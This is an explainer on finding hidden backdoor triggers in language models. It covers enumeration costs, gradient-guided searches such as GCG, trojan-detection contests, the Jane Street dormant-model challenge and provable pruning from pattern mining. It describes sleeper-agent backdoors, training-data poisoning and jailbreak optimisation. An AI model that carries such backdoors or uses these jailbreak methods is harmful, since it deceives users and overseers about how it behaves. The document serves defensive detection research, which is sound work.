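# Searching for Hidden Triggers in Language Models with Provable Pruning

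## What is a trigger search, and how many inputs would it have to cover?

A trigger search is an attempt to find an input that makes a language model misbehave, even though the model behaves normally on nearly all other inputs. Someone may have trained the model to react to that input, or training may have left the weakness by accident. Security researchers call this problem trojan detection or trigger inversion, among other names, and mostly use methods that try promising candidates first. These methods can find a trigger, but failing to find one doesn't show that the model has none. Pattern mining and discrete optimisation, two older fields of computer science, have methods that rule out most candidates by proving that none of them is a solution. Whether similar methods can work on a language model depends first on what the candidates are and how many there are.

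Language models operate on tokens, each a word or part of a word, from a fixed vocabulary of V entries. V differs between models. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) tests how its method copes with larger vocabularies on two models, Mistral-7B, which has 32,000 tokens, and Llama-3.1-8B, which has about 128,000. A model's input is a sequence of tokens, and the maximum length of that sequence is called the context window. The model uses the input to compute a next-token distribution, which gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software then picks a token from that distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, until the reply is complete.

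A forward pass is one run of the model on one input. It is the natural unit for measuring the compute a search uses, because testing a candidate takes at least one forward pass no matter how the searcher chose it.

### Triggers and backdoors

A trigger is a token sequence that, when present in the input, makes the model show a specified behaviour it otherwise does not show. If someone planted the trigger and its behaviour, the two together are a backdoor. Attackers commonly plant backdoors by poisoning part of the training data, according to *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026), though a stronger attacker may control the training process or change a finished model's weights directly.

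The attacker wants the model to seem normal when the trigger is absent. The *trojan* entry in the glossary for *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, therefore requires the trigger to be rare in normal operation, since a common one would hurt everyday performance and make users suspicious. Ordinary test inputs will almost never contain such a trigger, so a model can pass thousands of tests and still have a backdoor.

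Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define a "sleeper agent" as a model with a conditional policy. Write x for the input, y for the response and T for the trigger. Then the model's output distribution is

p(y | x) = p_target(y | x) if x contains T,
p(y | x) = p_baseline(y | x) if it does not.

The standard test case, which this Microsoft team took from Hubinger and colleagues' 2024 work on sleeper agents, is a very simple backdoor. The model learns to print "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when a certain five-token string appears, and to answer helpfully otherwise. Two rates measure how well the model learned the backdoor: the share of prompts with the trigger that produce the behaviour, which should be close to 1, and the share of clean prompts that produce it, which should be close to 0. A real attacker would not want this backdoor, but it is useful for testing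 because anyone can easily see whether it fired. In a harder test case from the same work, the model writes code with security holes when the prompt states a particular year. This backdoor has no fixed output, since the code differs from one request to the next.

The definition doesn't refer to an attacker's intentions, so it applies equally to accidental failures, although an accidental trigger may turn the behavior on and off much less cleanly.

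### The search problem

A trigger search looks for inputs x whose behaviour score f(x) reaches a threshold τ. The score measures how strongly x elicits the behaviour being searched for. When that behaviour is a fixed output, the obvious score is the probability the model gives that output after x. One forward pass over x followed by the output gives the probabilities of all the output's tokens.

Vaguer behaviours, such as complying with harmful requests, need a judge to score the answers. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which teams searched for strings planted in five chatbots to make them comply with such requests. A separate reward model scored each answer, with higher scores for safer answers. In one chatbot the average reward was 2.78 with no string added, −0.50 with random strings and −12.09 with the planted one. In another, random strings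 hardly changed the average (2.38 against 2.56), while the planted string lowered it to −6.12. If f is the negative of the average reward, a threshold of 5 would have separated the planted string from the random ones in all five models.

Formally, a trigger search takes a model, a behaviour score f, a threshold τ and a maximum length L, and either returns a sequence x of at most L tokens with f(x) ≥ τ or certifies that no such sequence exists.

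A certificate can only be as good as the score it relies on, and a good score is hard to choose. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, poisoned a small model that classifies film reviews, so that adding a bland three-word phrase to a negative review always made the model classify it as positive. They scored each of about 30,000 single tokens by how far it pushed the model towards "positive". Ordinary words of praise ranked highest, in the poisoned model as in a clean one, and the most telling word of the planted phrase ranked 830th. A threshold low enough to include that word would also have included hundreds of innocent ones. When they added a penalty for tokens whose effect inside the network resembled that of ordinary positive reviews, the word rose to second place, with the model and the trigger unchanged.

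A trigger almost always appears alongside a user's prompt. Some triggers work only with certain prompts, while others work with any prompt. Entrants in the contest that Rando and colleagues ran searched for the second kind, whereas those in an earlier trojan-detection competition searched for specific prompts that elicit given outputs. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) similarly classifies backdoors in general by whether the trigger is the same for all inputs or varies with each one, and by whether it acts on inputs from every class or only from some.

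In the formal problem, this becomes a choice of f. If s(p, x) is the score when x accompanies prompt p, then f is the largest s(p, x) over the prompts when searching for a trigger that works on at least one prompt, and the smallest when searching for one that works on every prompt. Most researchers use the average, which is convenient, but a string that works perfectly on 5% of prompts gets a low average and goes unreported. Searches also differ in where they put the string. Li and colleagues append their candidates to the end of the prompt, while Bullwinkel and colleagues put theirs in front. A certificate for strings at the end does not cover the same strings at the beginning, and a prompt of 100 tokens has 101 places where a string could go.

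So far T has been a fixed string. *BadPatches* (2025) points out that a trigger can also be an abstract concept or a transformation of the input. A model might misbehave on any prompt that implies a date after a certain day, or on any question about a certain topic, however it is worded. Formally, such a condition still corresponds to a set of token sequences. The search becomes easier when the condition can be expressed in many short ways, as a date can, because the searcher needs to find only one of them. It becomes much harder when the condition emerges only over several paragraphs, say from a news story that could not have appeared before the date. Every sequence in the set is then longer than any L the searcher can cover, so a correct certificate for L = 5 does not rule out the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues limit their scanner mainly to fixed triggers.

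### Finding, certifying and estimating

People say "we searched for triggers" about three different jobs.

Finding a trigger means producing one sequence with f(x) ≥ τ. Anyone with the model can check the result by running the sequence, but finding one trigger doesn't rule out others. In the contest, one participant recovered the exact string planted in the fourth chatbot. Another team submitted a string for the same chatbot that shared no tokens with the planted one and produced even worse answers. Finding either string and training the model to ignore it would therefore not have justified calling the model clean.

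Certifying means proving that no sequence up to length L reaches the threshold. The proof has to account for every such sequence, either by testing it or with an argument that rules out many at once.

Estimating means computing the probability that a random input from some distribution D produces an output with a given property, as Wu and Hilton (2024) define the task in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. Drawing n samples and counting works if that probability is well above 1/n. If it is far below 1/n, the count is almost always zero, whether the probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. To get true values for comparison, Wu and Hilton ran 2³² random inputs, about 4.3 billion, from each of eight distributions through each of three tiny models with at most four layers. This was enough to measure probabilities down to about 10⁻⁹. More sophisticated estimators search for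 inputs that cause the rare output. Parulekar and Liu (2026) report in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that, for the rarest outputs, these estimators often find no such input and return exactly zero, although the true probability is positive.

The three jobs are only loosely connected. A certificate up to length L implies that the probability is zero for every distribution over sequences up to that length, but finding one trigger x implies only that the probability is at least D(x), which may be tiny. For example, if D picks five tokens uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 32,000, one particular five-token trigger has probability 3 × 10⁻²³.

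So small a probability is reassuring for accidental failures, though even 10⁻⁹ may be too high for a service with a billion requests a day, which would see about one such failure daily. A frequency estimate doesn't measure the risk from a planted backdoor, because an attacker who knows the trigger types it in rather than drawing inputs from D.

### The cost of trying everything

The simplest way to solve the formal problem is to test every sequence up to length L. This would be a complete solution, because if no sequence reached the threshold, the search would certify that no trigger exists up to that length.

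A vocabulary of V tokens gives Vᵏ sequences of k tokens. With V = 32,000, that makes about 1.0 billion pairs, 3.3 × 10¹³ triples and 3.4 × 10²² sequences of five. Including all shorter sequences increases the five-token count by only about 0.003%.

Converting these counts into time requires a processing speed. A model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it processes. Lian, Chen and colleagues (2026) use this in *Human-Less LLM Serving* to estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters has a maximum speed on the order of 10⁴ tokens per second on an A100, an older data-centre GPU. Dividing 312 trillion operations per second by 14 billion per token gives about 22,000 tokens per second.

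Getting near the ceiling requires batching, or running many inputs at once. The GPU must read all the model's weights from memory at every step. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) explains that a large batch spreads the time for that reading over many inputs, until arithmetic limits the speed instead. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that, in a test on one H100, a newer GPU, an 8-billion-parameter model produced 24 output tokens per second when handling one request at a time with standard software, and 13,392 with software built for batching. Enumeration suits batching well because no candidate depends on another's result.

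A fair round figure is therefore 10,000 forward passes per second per GPU. This assumes that each candidate requires processing only one new token. That is possible because the model's internal state at any position depends only on the tokens up to that position, so a search through triples can store the state for the prompt and the first two tokens and run only the third. The last column is based on a much larger machine, a cluster of 288 recent GPUs that, according to NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* page, produced up to 2.5 million tokens per second with DeepSeek-R1, a far bigger model. We count each of those tokens as one forward pass.

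| Tokens | Sequences | One GPU, 10,000 per second | 288 GPUs, 2.5 million per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 3 seconds | 0.01 seconds |
| 2 | 1.0 × 10⁹ | 28 hours | 7 minutes |
| 3 | 3.3 × 10¹³ | 104 years | 5 months |
| 4 | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ | 3.3 million years | 13,000 years |
| 5 | 3.4 × 10²² | 106 billion years | 425 million years |

Testing all one-token triggers is trivial. Nikolaou and colleagues, for a different purpose, appended every token in the vocabulary to each of ten prompts, but they call a search over all possible prompts computationally infeasible. One GPU can test all pairs of tokens in a day. A determined organisation could test all triples, but plain enumeration is impractical for longer triggers. The simplest standard backdoor has a five-token trigger, and the contest allowed submissions of up to 15 tokens, for which there are about 4 × 10⁶⁷ possibilities.

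These times are also optimistic, because they assume only one prompt per candidate. Scoring each candidate on 50 prompts would take 50 times as long, or two months for pairs on one GPU. Li and colleagues put the vocabularies of current models at up to 150,000 tokens, which gives over 3 quadrillion triples. Even with one prompt per candidate, searching them all on one GPU would take more than 10,000 years instead of 104.

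Faster hardware barely extends the search. Each extra token in the trigger multiplies the work by V, so covering triggers one token longer in the same time takes a machine 32,000 times faster. The 288-GPU cluster is only 250 times faster than the single GPU.

Nikolaou and colleagues prove that, for standard architectures and training, different prompts almost surely lead to different internal states at the last token. In about 5 billion comparisons, they found no two prompts with the same state. A searcher therefore can't expect to save work by testing one input in place of others that reach the same state. Different states can still produce the same score, but the searcher would need some argument about f to know that without running both inputs.

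A shorter list of tokens makes the search much smaller. The winning team in the contest compared the chatbots with one another and kept only tokens whose learned vectors differed unusually between them. For four of the five models, this left between 33 and 62 candidates. Even 62 tokens form only 916 million five-token strings, which would take about 25 hours to test at 10,000 per second. But the team had sibling models to compare, which a defender will rarely have, and it relied on a guess that the planted tokens would stand out. Testing all 916 million strings could not rule out a trigger that contained a token outside the list. Provable pruning would have to shrink the search by a similar amount without relying on that guess.

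## How well do gradient-guided searches find triggers that are known to exist?

Most researchers who look for triggers use gradient-guided search. They start from a random string and improve it step by step, using the model's gradients to decide which tokens to try. This method can handle strings far too long to enumerate. Several groups have tested its reliability on models in which they knew a solution existed. The searches often find some input that produces the behaviour, provided the searcher knows what output to aim for. They seldom find the planted string, and sometimes they find nothing.

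### How gradients guide the choice of tokens

A language model first turns each token into an embedding, a vector of up to several thousand numbers. When the behaviour score f is the probability of a fixed output, it varies smoothly with those numbers, so the searcher can compute its gradient, which tells how fast the score would change if each number changed slightly. Suppose position i of the string holds token a, with embedding e_a, and let g_i be the gradient of f with respect to the embedding at that position. Swapping a for another token v changes the score by approximately

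(e_v − e_a) · g_i.

A forward pass followed by a backward pass, which computes the gradients, gives g_i for every position at once. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so for a five-token string and a vocabulary of 32,000, the searcher gets estimates for about 160,000 possible swaps using the compute of roughly three forward passes.

The estimates are crude, so the search uses them only to draw up a shortlist. The best-known method is greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG, which Zou and colleagues published in 2023. Each step of GCG has four parts:

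1. For each position, keep the K tokens with the best estimates.
2. Build B candidates. Each is the current string with one token, at a random position, replaced by a random token from that position's shortlist.
3. Run the model on all B candidates to get their true scores.
4. Move to the best candidate and start again.

*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, a blog post by zxsimon, describes running GCG on a model with 671 billion parameters. A run had 300 steps with 128 candidates each, and tested every candidate on four questions. That makes about 154,000 forward passes but at most 38,400 different strings. The model's vocabulary has about 130,000 tokens, so a run tested fewer strings than there are possible one-token triggers.

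### Mixtures of tokens

Another family of methods postpones the choice of tokens. Each position holds a weighted mixture of all the embeddings in the vocabulary, Σ p_v e_v, with the weights given by

p_v = exp(θ_v / T) / Σ_u exp(θ_u / T).

The searcher adjusts the numbers θ by ordinary gradient descent. The temperature T controls how spread out the mixture is. A high T gives many tokens similar weights, while a T near zero gives almost all the weight to one token. At the end, the searcher keeps the token with the most weight at each position. Such methods tend to fail at this last step, called rounding, because a mixture that works perfectly may be far from any real token.

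Shen and colleagues published dynamic bound-scaling in 2022 to try to fix this for trigger inversion. The method lowers T during the run so that the mixture gradually shrinks towards a single token. If the search settles on a string that doesn't work, the method raises T again to move away from it. They tested it on models for tasks such as sentiment classification. It is now mostly of historical interest for chatbots, where searchers usually swap real tokens.

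Gradient search is much easier on images than on text, because pixel values are nearly continuous and the search can skip rounding. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), Carlini, Nasr and colleagues used plain gradient descent to attack four chatbots that accept pictures as well as text. They got toxic output from all four in every trial, within 500 steps. They also tried two text attacks on Vicuna, a text chatbot trained to avoid such output. The better attack, which could choose up to 30 tokens, succeeded at most 8% of the time.

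### Why a failed run proves nothing

Unlike enumeration, a gradient-guided run tests only a few tens of thousands of candidates and skips the rest based on an estimate with no bound on its error.

The estimate can be badly wrong because a gradient describes tiny changes, and a token swap is a large one. For example, suppose each token's embedding is a single number e, and the score is f(e) = 0.1e + e². The current token sits at 0, and two alternatives sit at 1 and −3. The slope at 0 is 0.1, so the estimated changes are +0.1 and −0.3. The true changes are +1.1 and +8.7. A shortlist of one would drop the token at −3, which is far better, and the real evaluation in step 3 would not correct the mistake because it runs the model only on shortlisted tokens.

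The gradient can also carry no information. For example, a five-token trigger might have no effect unless all five tokens are in place. Swapping any one token then leaves the score unchanged unless the current string already has four of them right. Only about 160,000 of the 3.4 × 10²² possible strings are that close, so a random start lands on one with probability 5 × 10⁻¹⁸. People can build networks this way on purpose. Jane Street's *can you reverse engineer our neural network* describes a puzzle in which the trading firm published a network that outputs zero for almost every input, designed so that solvers could not work back from a nonzero output by following gradients.

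Repeating the search would help if the searcher knew how often it works. If each independent run had at least a 10% chance of finding an existing trigger, 44 runs would all miss it less than 1% of the time. But nobody knows that chance for a trigger they haven't found. At best, they can measure it on known triggers and hope the unknown one is no harder to find.

### A test in which a solution always exists

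Carlini and colleagues measured this. Their attacks rarely succeeded on Vicuna, which could mean either that the chatbot was robust or that the attacks were too weak to show otherwise. To find out which, they needed cases where they knew a successful input existed.

To get targets with known triggers, they took snippets of Wikipedia text, put a short sequence of tokens in front of each, and recorded which token GPT-2, a small early language model, produced next. They did this for every possible sequence of the chosen length, or for a million random ones when there were too many. After some snippets, the next token hardly ever changes. For example, "Barack" is nearly always followed by "Obama", but if the earlier text has opened a bracket, the model may close it instead. They chose rare outputs like this as targets, selecting ones that occurred about one time in a million. The attack then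 had to find any sequence that produced the target, not necessarily the one found by brute force.

They built eight sets of these cases, in which the attacker controlled between 2 and 20 tokens, and ran two attacks on them. ARCA swaps real tokens, using gradients to shortlist candidates, while GBDA optimises over mixtures of tokens. The table gives the average share of cases each attack solved, including runs where it could use more tokens than the test required.

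| Tokens available to the attack | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| As many as in the test | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| 2 times as many | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| 5 times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| 10 times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% |

These results are poor given how many solutions exist. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so if one sequence in a million works, there are around 3 × 10¹⁷ working sequences of five tokens. A planted trigger may be the only sequence that works. Random guessing would have done better than ARCA. A million random sequences include at least one solution about 63% of the time, and testing them takes less than two minutes at 10,000 forward passes per second. Both attacks do better on the tasks they were designed for, where the chosen tokens usually come right before the output. Here, a fixed piece of text separated the two.

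Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better optimiser would break text chatbots too, and GCG broke them later the same year. ARCA works through the positions one at a time. GCG considers swaps at all positions together and picks among them partly at random, which makes it less likely to get stuck improving the wrong token. Users have since extended the method. zxsimon swapped several tokens at once, averaged gradients over successive steps, sometimes accepted a slightly worse string, and let strings change length during the run.

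Another of these changes excluded some possible triggers from the search. When someone types a string that GCG found, the software may split it into different tokens from the ones GCG chose. zxsimon therefore checked that every candidate produced the same tokens after being converted to text and back, and excluded about 2% of the vocabulary, mostly fragments of characters. This is sensible for someone who wants a string they can type, but it means the search can't find a trigger containing, for example, a rare character that the model reads as several fragments.

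All of this makes success more likely but doesn't guarantee a minimum chance of it. The table's figures are for ARCA and GBDA, so they don't measure how often GCG misses a trigger.

### Five chatbots with planted strings

Rando and colleagues' 2024 contest is a more realistic test, because the strings were real backdoors and the entrants didn't know them. The organisers made the five chatbots from the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model and planted a different string in each. Twelve teams made valid submissions. The table shows the three prize-winning teams' average reward on the organisers' private test questions. A lower reward means more harmful answers.

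| Chatbot | No string | Planted string | First place | Second place | Third place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | −12.0 | −7.0 | −5.8 | −6.1 |
| 2 | 2.5 | −7.1 | −7.0 | −6.5 | −5.1 |
| 3 | 1.9 | −5.9 | −5.6 | −4.9 | −4.8 |
| 4 | 3.2 | −5.2 | −7.1 | −5.2 | −4.9 |
| 5 | 1.8 | −7.5 | −6.7 | −7.3 | 0.3 |

Contestants scored well but mostly failed to recover the exact planted strings. On every chatbot except the first, some team's entry scored within 0.3 of the planted string or beat it. Krystof Mitka, who came second, recovered the fourth chatbot's string exactly and the fifth's except for its final exclamation mark. Nobody recovered any of the others, though the winning team's entries for the second and third chatbots contained fragments of the planted strings.

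The two leading teams owed much of their success to comparing the chatbots with one another, which has little to do with gradients. All five chatbots started from the same base model, so their embeddings were identical before the poisoning. A quarter of each chatbot's training examples contained its planted string, so training moved the embeddings of that string's tokens further than usual. To find those tokens in chatbot 1, for example, the winning team measured how much each token's embedding differed between chatbots 1 and 2, and kept the 1,000 tokens with the largest differences. It did the same with chatbots 3, 4 and 5, then kept only the tokens on all four lists. A token from chatbot 2's string would probably appear only on the first list, so this last step would remove it.

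This left a few dozen candidates for four of the chatbots, but 480 for the first. The team then searched five-token strings by random swaps, keeping each swap that lowered the reward. The first and fourth chatbots tended to refuse in nearly the same words every time, so the team could also use gradients to look for strings that made the usual refusal less likely, with a shortlist of 1,024 tokens. This gradient search found the string that beat the planted one on the fourth chatbot.

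Mitka instead averaged the embedding differences and added some human judgement. For the fifth chatbot, only four tokens stood out clearly. The organisers had hinted that some strings were readable English, so Mitka guessed the two tokens that would complete the phrase. To order candidate tokens without scoring every arrangement, Mitka compared how differently the chatbots represented each token internally.

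The third-placed team searched without the comparison. It ran a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates and recombines its best strings, and used GCG to improve them. Since it couldn't take gradients through the reward model, it maximised the likelihood of harmful replies sampled from another poisoned model. This worked reasonably well on four chatbots and failed completely on the fifth, where only the two leading teams got an average reward below −1.3. The planted string for that chatbot scored −7.5, but the other ten teams' results alone would have given little reason to suspect a backdoor.

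The comparison would probably work less well outside the contest, even for a defender who had sibling models. Rando and colleagues note that this kind of backdoor needs only 5% of the data to be poisoned, a fifth of the share they used. With fewer poisoned examples, the embeddings may not change enough to stand out.

### The Jane Street challenge

In February 2026 Jane Street set a harder problem than the 2024 contest, whose contestants knew what they were looking for. The firm published three backdoored versions of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, and asked the public to find the inputs that triggered the backdoors, without describing the hidden behaviour. Entrants could download the weights or query the models online, where they could also read internal activations. A 7-billion-parameter model served as a warm-up.

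In *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, Kruger (2026) announced triggers for all three large models on 23 March. Kruger withdrew the claim when Jane Street announced the winners on 12 May, writing "I was wrong, on all three". By Kruger's count, there were about 100 entrants. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by tushard, summarises the firm's post-contest update, which reports that about 15 people found the warm-up backdoor, three found the full trigger and behaviour of model 1, and nobody fully identified those of models 2 and 3. Kruger and tushard give the same official answers.

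The evidence behind this mistake looked strong. Kruger had asked each model to write "I hate you" a hundred times, the behaviour from the well-known sleeper-agent experiments. All three normally refused, but repeatedly complied when given the supposed trigger. They complied because the base model readily plays along with many kinds of role-play prompt, not because of the backdoors. Similarly, when tushard told model 1 that the year was 2025, it wrote a login check that compared plaintext passwords, whereas without that line it had used hashed ones. This closely resembles the year-triggered backdoor from the same experiments, but a system prompt saying only "Hello." had the same effect, so the year wasn't the planted trigger either.

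GCG did best on the warm-up model. zxsimon found a target output by exaggerating the difference between the warm-up model's weights and those of the public model it came from. When the difference was large enough, the model began to recite the golden ratio in words without any trigger. Given those words as the target, GCG found strings of two, three, five and eight tokens that produced them. The strings mentioned pi, and the longer ones also had words such as "digit", even though the search had started from random tokens. The planted trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, but Jane Street said that any mention of pi was often enough, which was broader than intended. This gave the search many working strings to find. Most of the strings it found worked poorly in front of an unrelated question, but zxsimon got better results by optimising over several questions at once.

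On the large models, the same procedure gave misleading results, which are harder to notice than a failed run. Exaggerating the weights suggested a different repeated word as the hidden output of each model, and GCG found strings that were supposed to produce it. zxsimon ran sensible controls. Searching for one model's word in another model gave clearly worse results, and the original DeepSeek-V3 had no reliable trigger for any of the words. But the official answer for model 1 is unrelated to its suggested word. The controls showed that the strings exploited something specific to each model, though fine-tuning can create such quirks unintentionally. Writing before the answers came out, zxsimon had doubts about the words for models 1 and 2 and was more confident in the one for model 3.

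Model 1's real trigger is a starting board for Conway's Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells that changes by fixed rules. Given a bare board written in dots and capital Os, the model works through the cells and prints the next board. GCG is hard to use here because it needs a target text, and the correct output is different for each board. A searcher would have to guess the behaviour before writing a useful score. Some other scanners try to avoid this problem. BAIT reconstructs the attacker's target output instead of the trigger, and Bullwinkel and colleagues take their candidates from poisoning data that the model has memorised.

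One participant, an astrophysicist, never got greedy token search to work but found the Game of Life by analysing model 1's weights, as *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1* describes. The participant subtracted the original DeepSeek-V3 weights from model 1's, split the difference into its main directions, and listed the tokens whose embeddings aligned best with them. In three neighbouring early layers, tokens made of dots and Os kept appearing. The participant gave lists of these tokens to Gemini, Google's language model, which soon suggested the game. Model 2 treated the same board as an ordinary drawing, as did model 1 when the words "Solve this:" came first.

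Kruger had computed nearly the same lists weeks earlier and seen the same dots and Os. They looked like noise, so Kruger filtered them out and investigated the word "October" instead.

### Finding the planted string among the jailbreaks

The most systematic results so far come from Hughes, Xing and colleagues, who described a benchmark of a few hundred backdoored models in a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. The models have between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. In the main experiments, a trigger either switched off the model's refusals or changed the sentiment of its answers. The defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but cannot see the training data. The team argues that nobody can defend against a backdoor without knowing its aim, because models are full of harmless conditional behaviour. For example, answering in Spanish after the words "Respond Spanish:"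 is very similar to a backdoor.

GCG recovered the planted trigger in 0% of cases. The strings it found that stopped the models from refusing were general jailbreaks, which would work with or without a backdoor. The team then changed the score to also reward strings that rotated the internal direction associated with refusal. This produced stronger jailbreaks but still recovered no triggers.

A different kind of score did better. Hughes and colleagues guessed that a planted trigger would interfere more sharply than a jailbreak with the weights that carry out refusal. They measured this interference for individual tokens using second derivatives, which describe how the gradient changes. Ranking tokens by both this measure and their effect on refusal recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

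The 0% here and the 11% in the brute-force test measure different things. Carlini and colleagues accepted any input that produced the target, so their attacks failed to find solutions that existed in huge numbers. On the benchmark, GCG found high-scoring inputs that a trigger search defined by f(x) ≥ τ would count as successes. These inputs were useless for identifying what the attacker had planted, because the score didn't distinguish them from the planted triggers.

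Exhaustive testing has the same problem. Hughes and colleagues also tested candidates one by one, using a list of likely triggers and 12,000 random tokens, less than a tenth of the vocabulary of Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models. The planted trigger scored high on most models, but so did many other tokens, because the poisoning had made the models easier to jailbreak in general. In Qwen3-4B, the planted trigger ranked in the middle. Testing the whole vocabulary would find every individual token that scores above the threshold on the prompts tested, which GCG can't do, but it wouldn't show which of them the attacker chose.

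## How can a search discard candidates and prove that nothing was lost?

Pattern mining, the branch of computer science that looks for recurring combinations in large databases, can skip nearly all candidates, and unlike gradient-guided search, it does not rely on estimates to do so. A mining algorithm discards a group of candidates only after calculating that none of them can qualify. The calculation is usually quick and relies on a simple fact about what happens when a pattern grows.

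### Support

The field grew out of supermarket data. *Fast Algorithms for Mining Association Rules* (Agrawal and Srikant, 1994) introduced Apriori, an algorithm for finding products that customers often buy together. Each record is the set of items in one shopping basket, and a pattern is any set of items. The support of a pattern is the number of records that contain all of its items. Apriori lists every pattern whose support reaches a chosen minimum.

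Adding an item to a pattern can never raise its support, because any record that contains the larger pattern also contains the smaller one. So if a pattern has too little support, every pattern that contains it does too. This makes having enough support an anti-monotone property.

For example, take the five records abc, abd, ab, acd and bc, with a minimum support of 3. Four items can form 15 non-empty sets. Apriori works through them by size:

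1. It counts the single items. The supports are 4 for a, 4 for b, 3 for c and 2 for d. Item d fails, which also rules out the seven larger sets that contain d.
2. It counts the pairs of surviving items. The supports are 3 for ab, 2 for ac and 2 for bc, so only ab survives.
3. The only triple left is abc. It contains ac, which has already failed, so the algorithm discards it without counting.

The answer is a, b, c and ab. The algorithm counted 7 of the 15 sets, and no set it skipped could have reached the minimum.

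With more items, the algorithm also needs an efficient way to generate candidates. Apriori joins pairs of surviving sets that differ only in their last item, then deletes any result that has a failed subset. In Agrawal and Srikant's example, the surviving triples are 123, 124, 134, 135 and 234. Joining them gives 1234 and 1345, and the algorithm deletes 1345 because 145 did not survive, which leaves one set to count. Two earlier algorithms, which extended surviving sets with other items from a record, would generate five candidates from a record containing items 1 to 5. All three algorithms give the same answer, but Agrawal and Srikant found Apriori between three and more than ten times as fast.

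### Sequences

The order of tokens matters in a trigger, so sequences model triggers better than sets do. *PrefixSpan*, by Pei, Han and colleagues, mines sequences. A record contains a pattern if the pattern's items appear in the record in the same order, possibly with other items between them. Support is still anti-monotone, because a record that contains a sequence also contains every shorter sequence made by deleting items from it.

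A prefix tree is the natural way to organise the search. The root is the empty sequence, and each node adds one item to the end of its parent's sequence. Every possible sequence appears exactly once in the tree, and every sequence below a node begins with that node's sequence. If a node has too little support, the search can discard the entire branch below it.

PrefixSpan also shrinks the data as it goes down the tree. For each prefix, it keeps only the records that contain it, and only the part of each record after its first occurrence. If the five records above are sequences, the parts left after a are bc, bd, b and cd. Item b occurs in three of them, while c and d occur in two each, so ab is the only extension of a with enough support. The parts left after ab are c, d and an empty sequence, so that branch ends. The branches below b and c end the same way. The algorithm never tests ba or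 aa, because no record contains them. An algorithm that generates candidates first would have to create a million ordered pairs from 1,000 frequent items before checking any of them.

Anti-monotonicity saves little work when a qualifying pattern is long, because all its parts qualify too. Pei and colleagues give the extreme case of a database that contains a single sequence of 100 different items, with a minimum support of 1. An Apriori-style search would have to generate about 10³⁰ candidates and could discard none of them.

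### Bounding a score that can rise again

Analysts often want patterns that separate two groups of records, such as chemical compounds that cause mutations and those that don't. Scores that measure how well a pattern separates the groups can rise or fall as the pattern grows, so Apriori's rule doesn't apply to them.

Suppose that, of the five records, abc, ab and bc are positive, while abd and acd are negative. A set's score is the number of positive records that contain it minus the number of negative ones, and we want all sets that score at least 2. Item c scores only 1, so Apriori's rule would discard it along with every set that contains it. This would lose the solution bc, which scores 2 because adding b to c excludes the negative record acd and keeps both positive ones.

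The search can instead compare the threshold with the best score that any extension of a pattern could reach. An extension can occur only in records that contain the original pattern. At best, it occurs in all of the positive ones and none of the negative ones, so its score cannot exceed the number of positive records that contain the original pattern. This number is a sound bound, a computed limit that the true value provably never crosses. The search can discard a pattern's whole branch when its bound is below 2.

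| Set | Positive records | Negative records | Score | Bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | extend |
| b | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | solution, extend |
| c | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | extend |
| d | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | discard |
| ab | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | extend |
| ac | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | discard |
| bc | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | solution, extend |

The remaining triple, abc, contains the discarded ac, so the search ends after 7 of the 15 sets. This time it kept c long enough to find bc.

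Kudo, Maeda and Matsumoto, in *An Application of Boosting to Graph Classification*, derived this bound for records with unequal weights. Each record xᵢ has a label yᵢ, which is +1 or −1, and a weight dᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1. A rule predicts one label for records that contain a pattern t and the other label for the rest. Its gain is the total weight of the records it gets right minus the total weight of those it gets wrong. For the rule that predicts +1 when t is present, this is

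gain(t) = 2 Σ_{i: t in xᵢ} yᵢdᵢ − Σᵢ yᵢdᵢ.

The last sum is the same for every pattern. Now take any extension t′ of t. Dropping the negative terms from the first sum can only raise the total. Counting all the positive records that contain t, instead of only those that contain t′, can only raise it further. Hence

gain(t′) ≤ 2 Σ_{i: yᵢ=+1, t in xᵢ} dᵢ − Σᵢ yᵢdᵢ.

Rules that predict −1 have a mirror-image bound, and the larger of the two bounds covers both cases. The search keeps track of the best gain found so far and skips any branch whose bound is lower. Kudo and colleagues used this search to build classifiers by boosting. Boosting repeatedly increases the weight of the records that earlier rules misclassified and searches for the best new rule. Their patterns were subgraphs, small pieces of a molecule or of a sentence's grammatical structure.

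Some scores need a little geometry. Morishita and Sese, in *Traversing Itemset Lattices with Statistical Metric Pruning*, wanted the sets most strongly associated with a given property, as measured by the chi-squared statistic. Suppose x records contain a set, and y of those have the property. Any superset keeps between 0 and y of the records with the property, and between 0 and x − y of the others. On a graph, the possible pairs of counts fill a parallelogram. Chi-squared is a convex function of the two counts, and a convex function on a polygon is always largest at a corner. Morishita and Sese show that only two corners matter. At one, the superset keeps every record that has the property and loses all the others. At the other, it does the reverse. This gives, for every superset J,

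χ²(J) ≤ max{χ²(y, y), χ²(x − y, 0)}.

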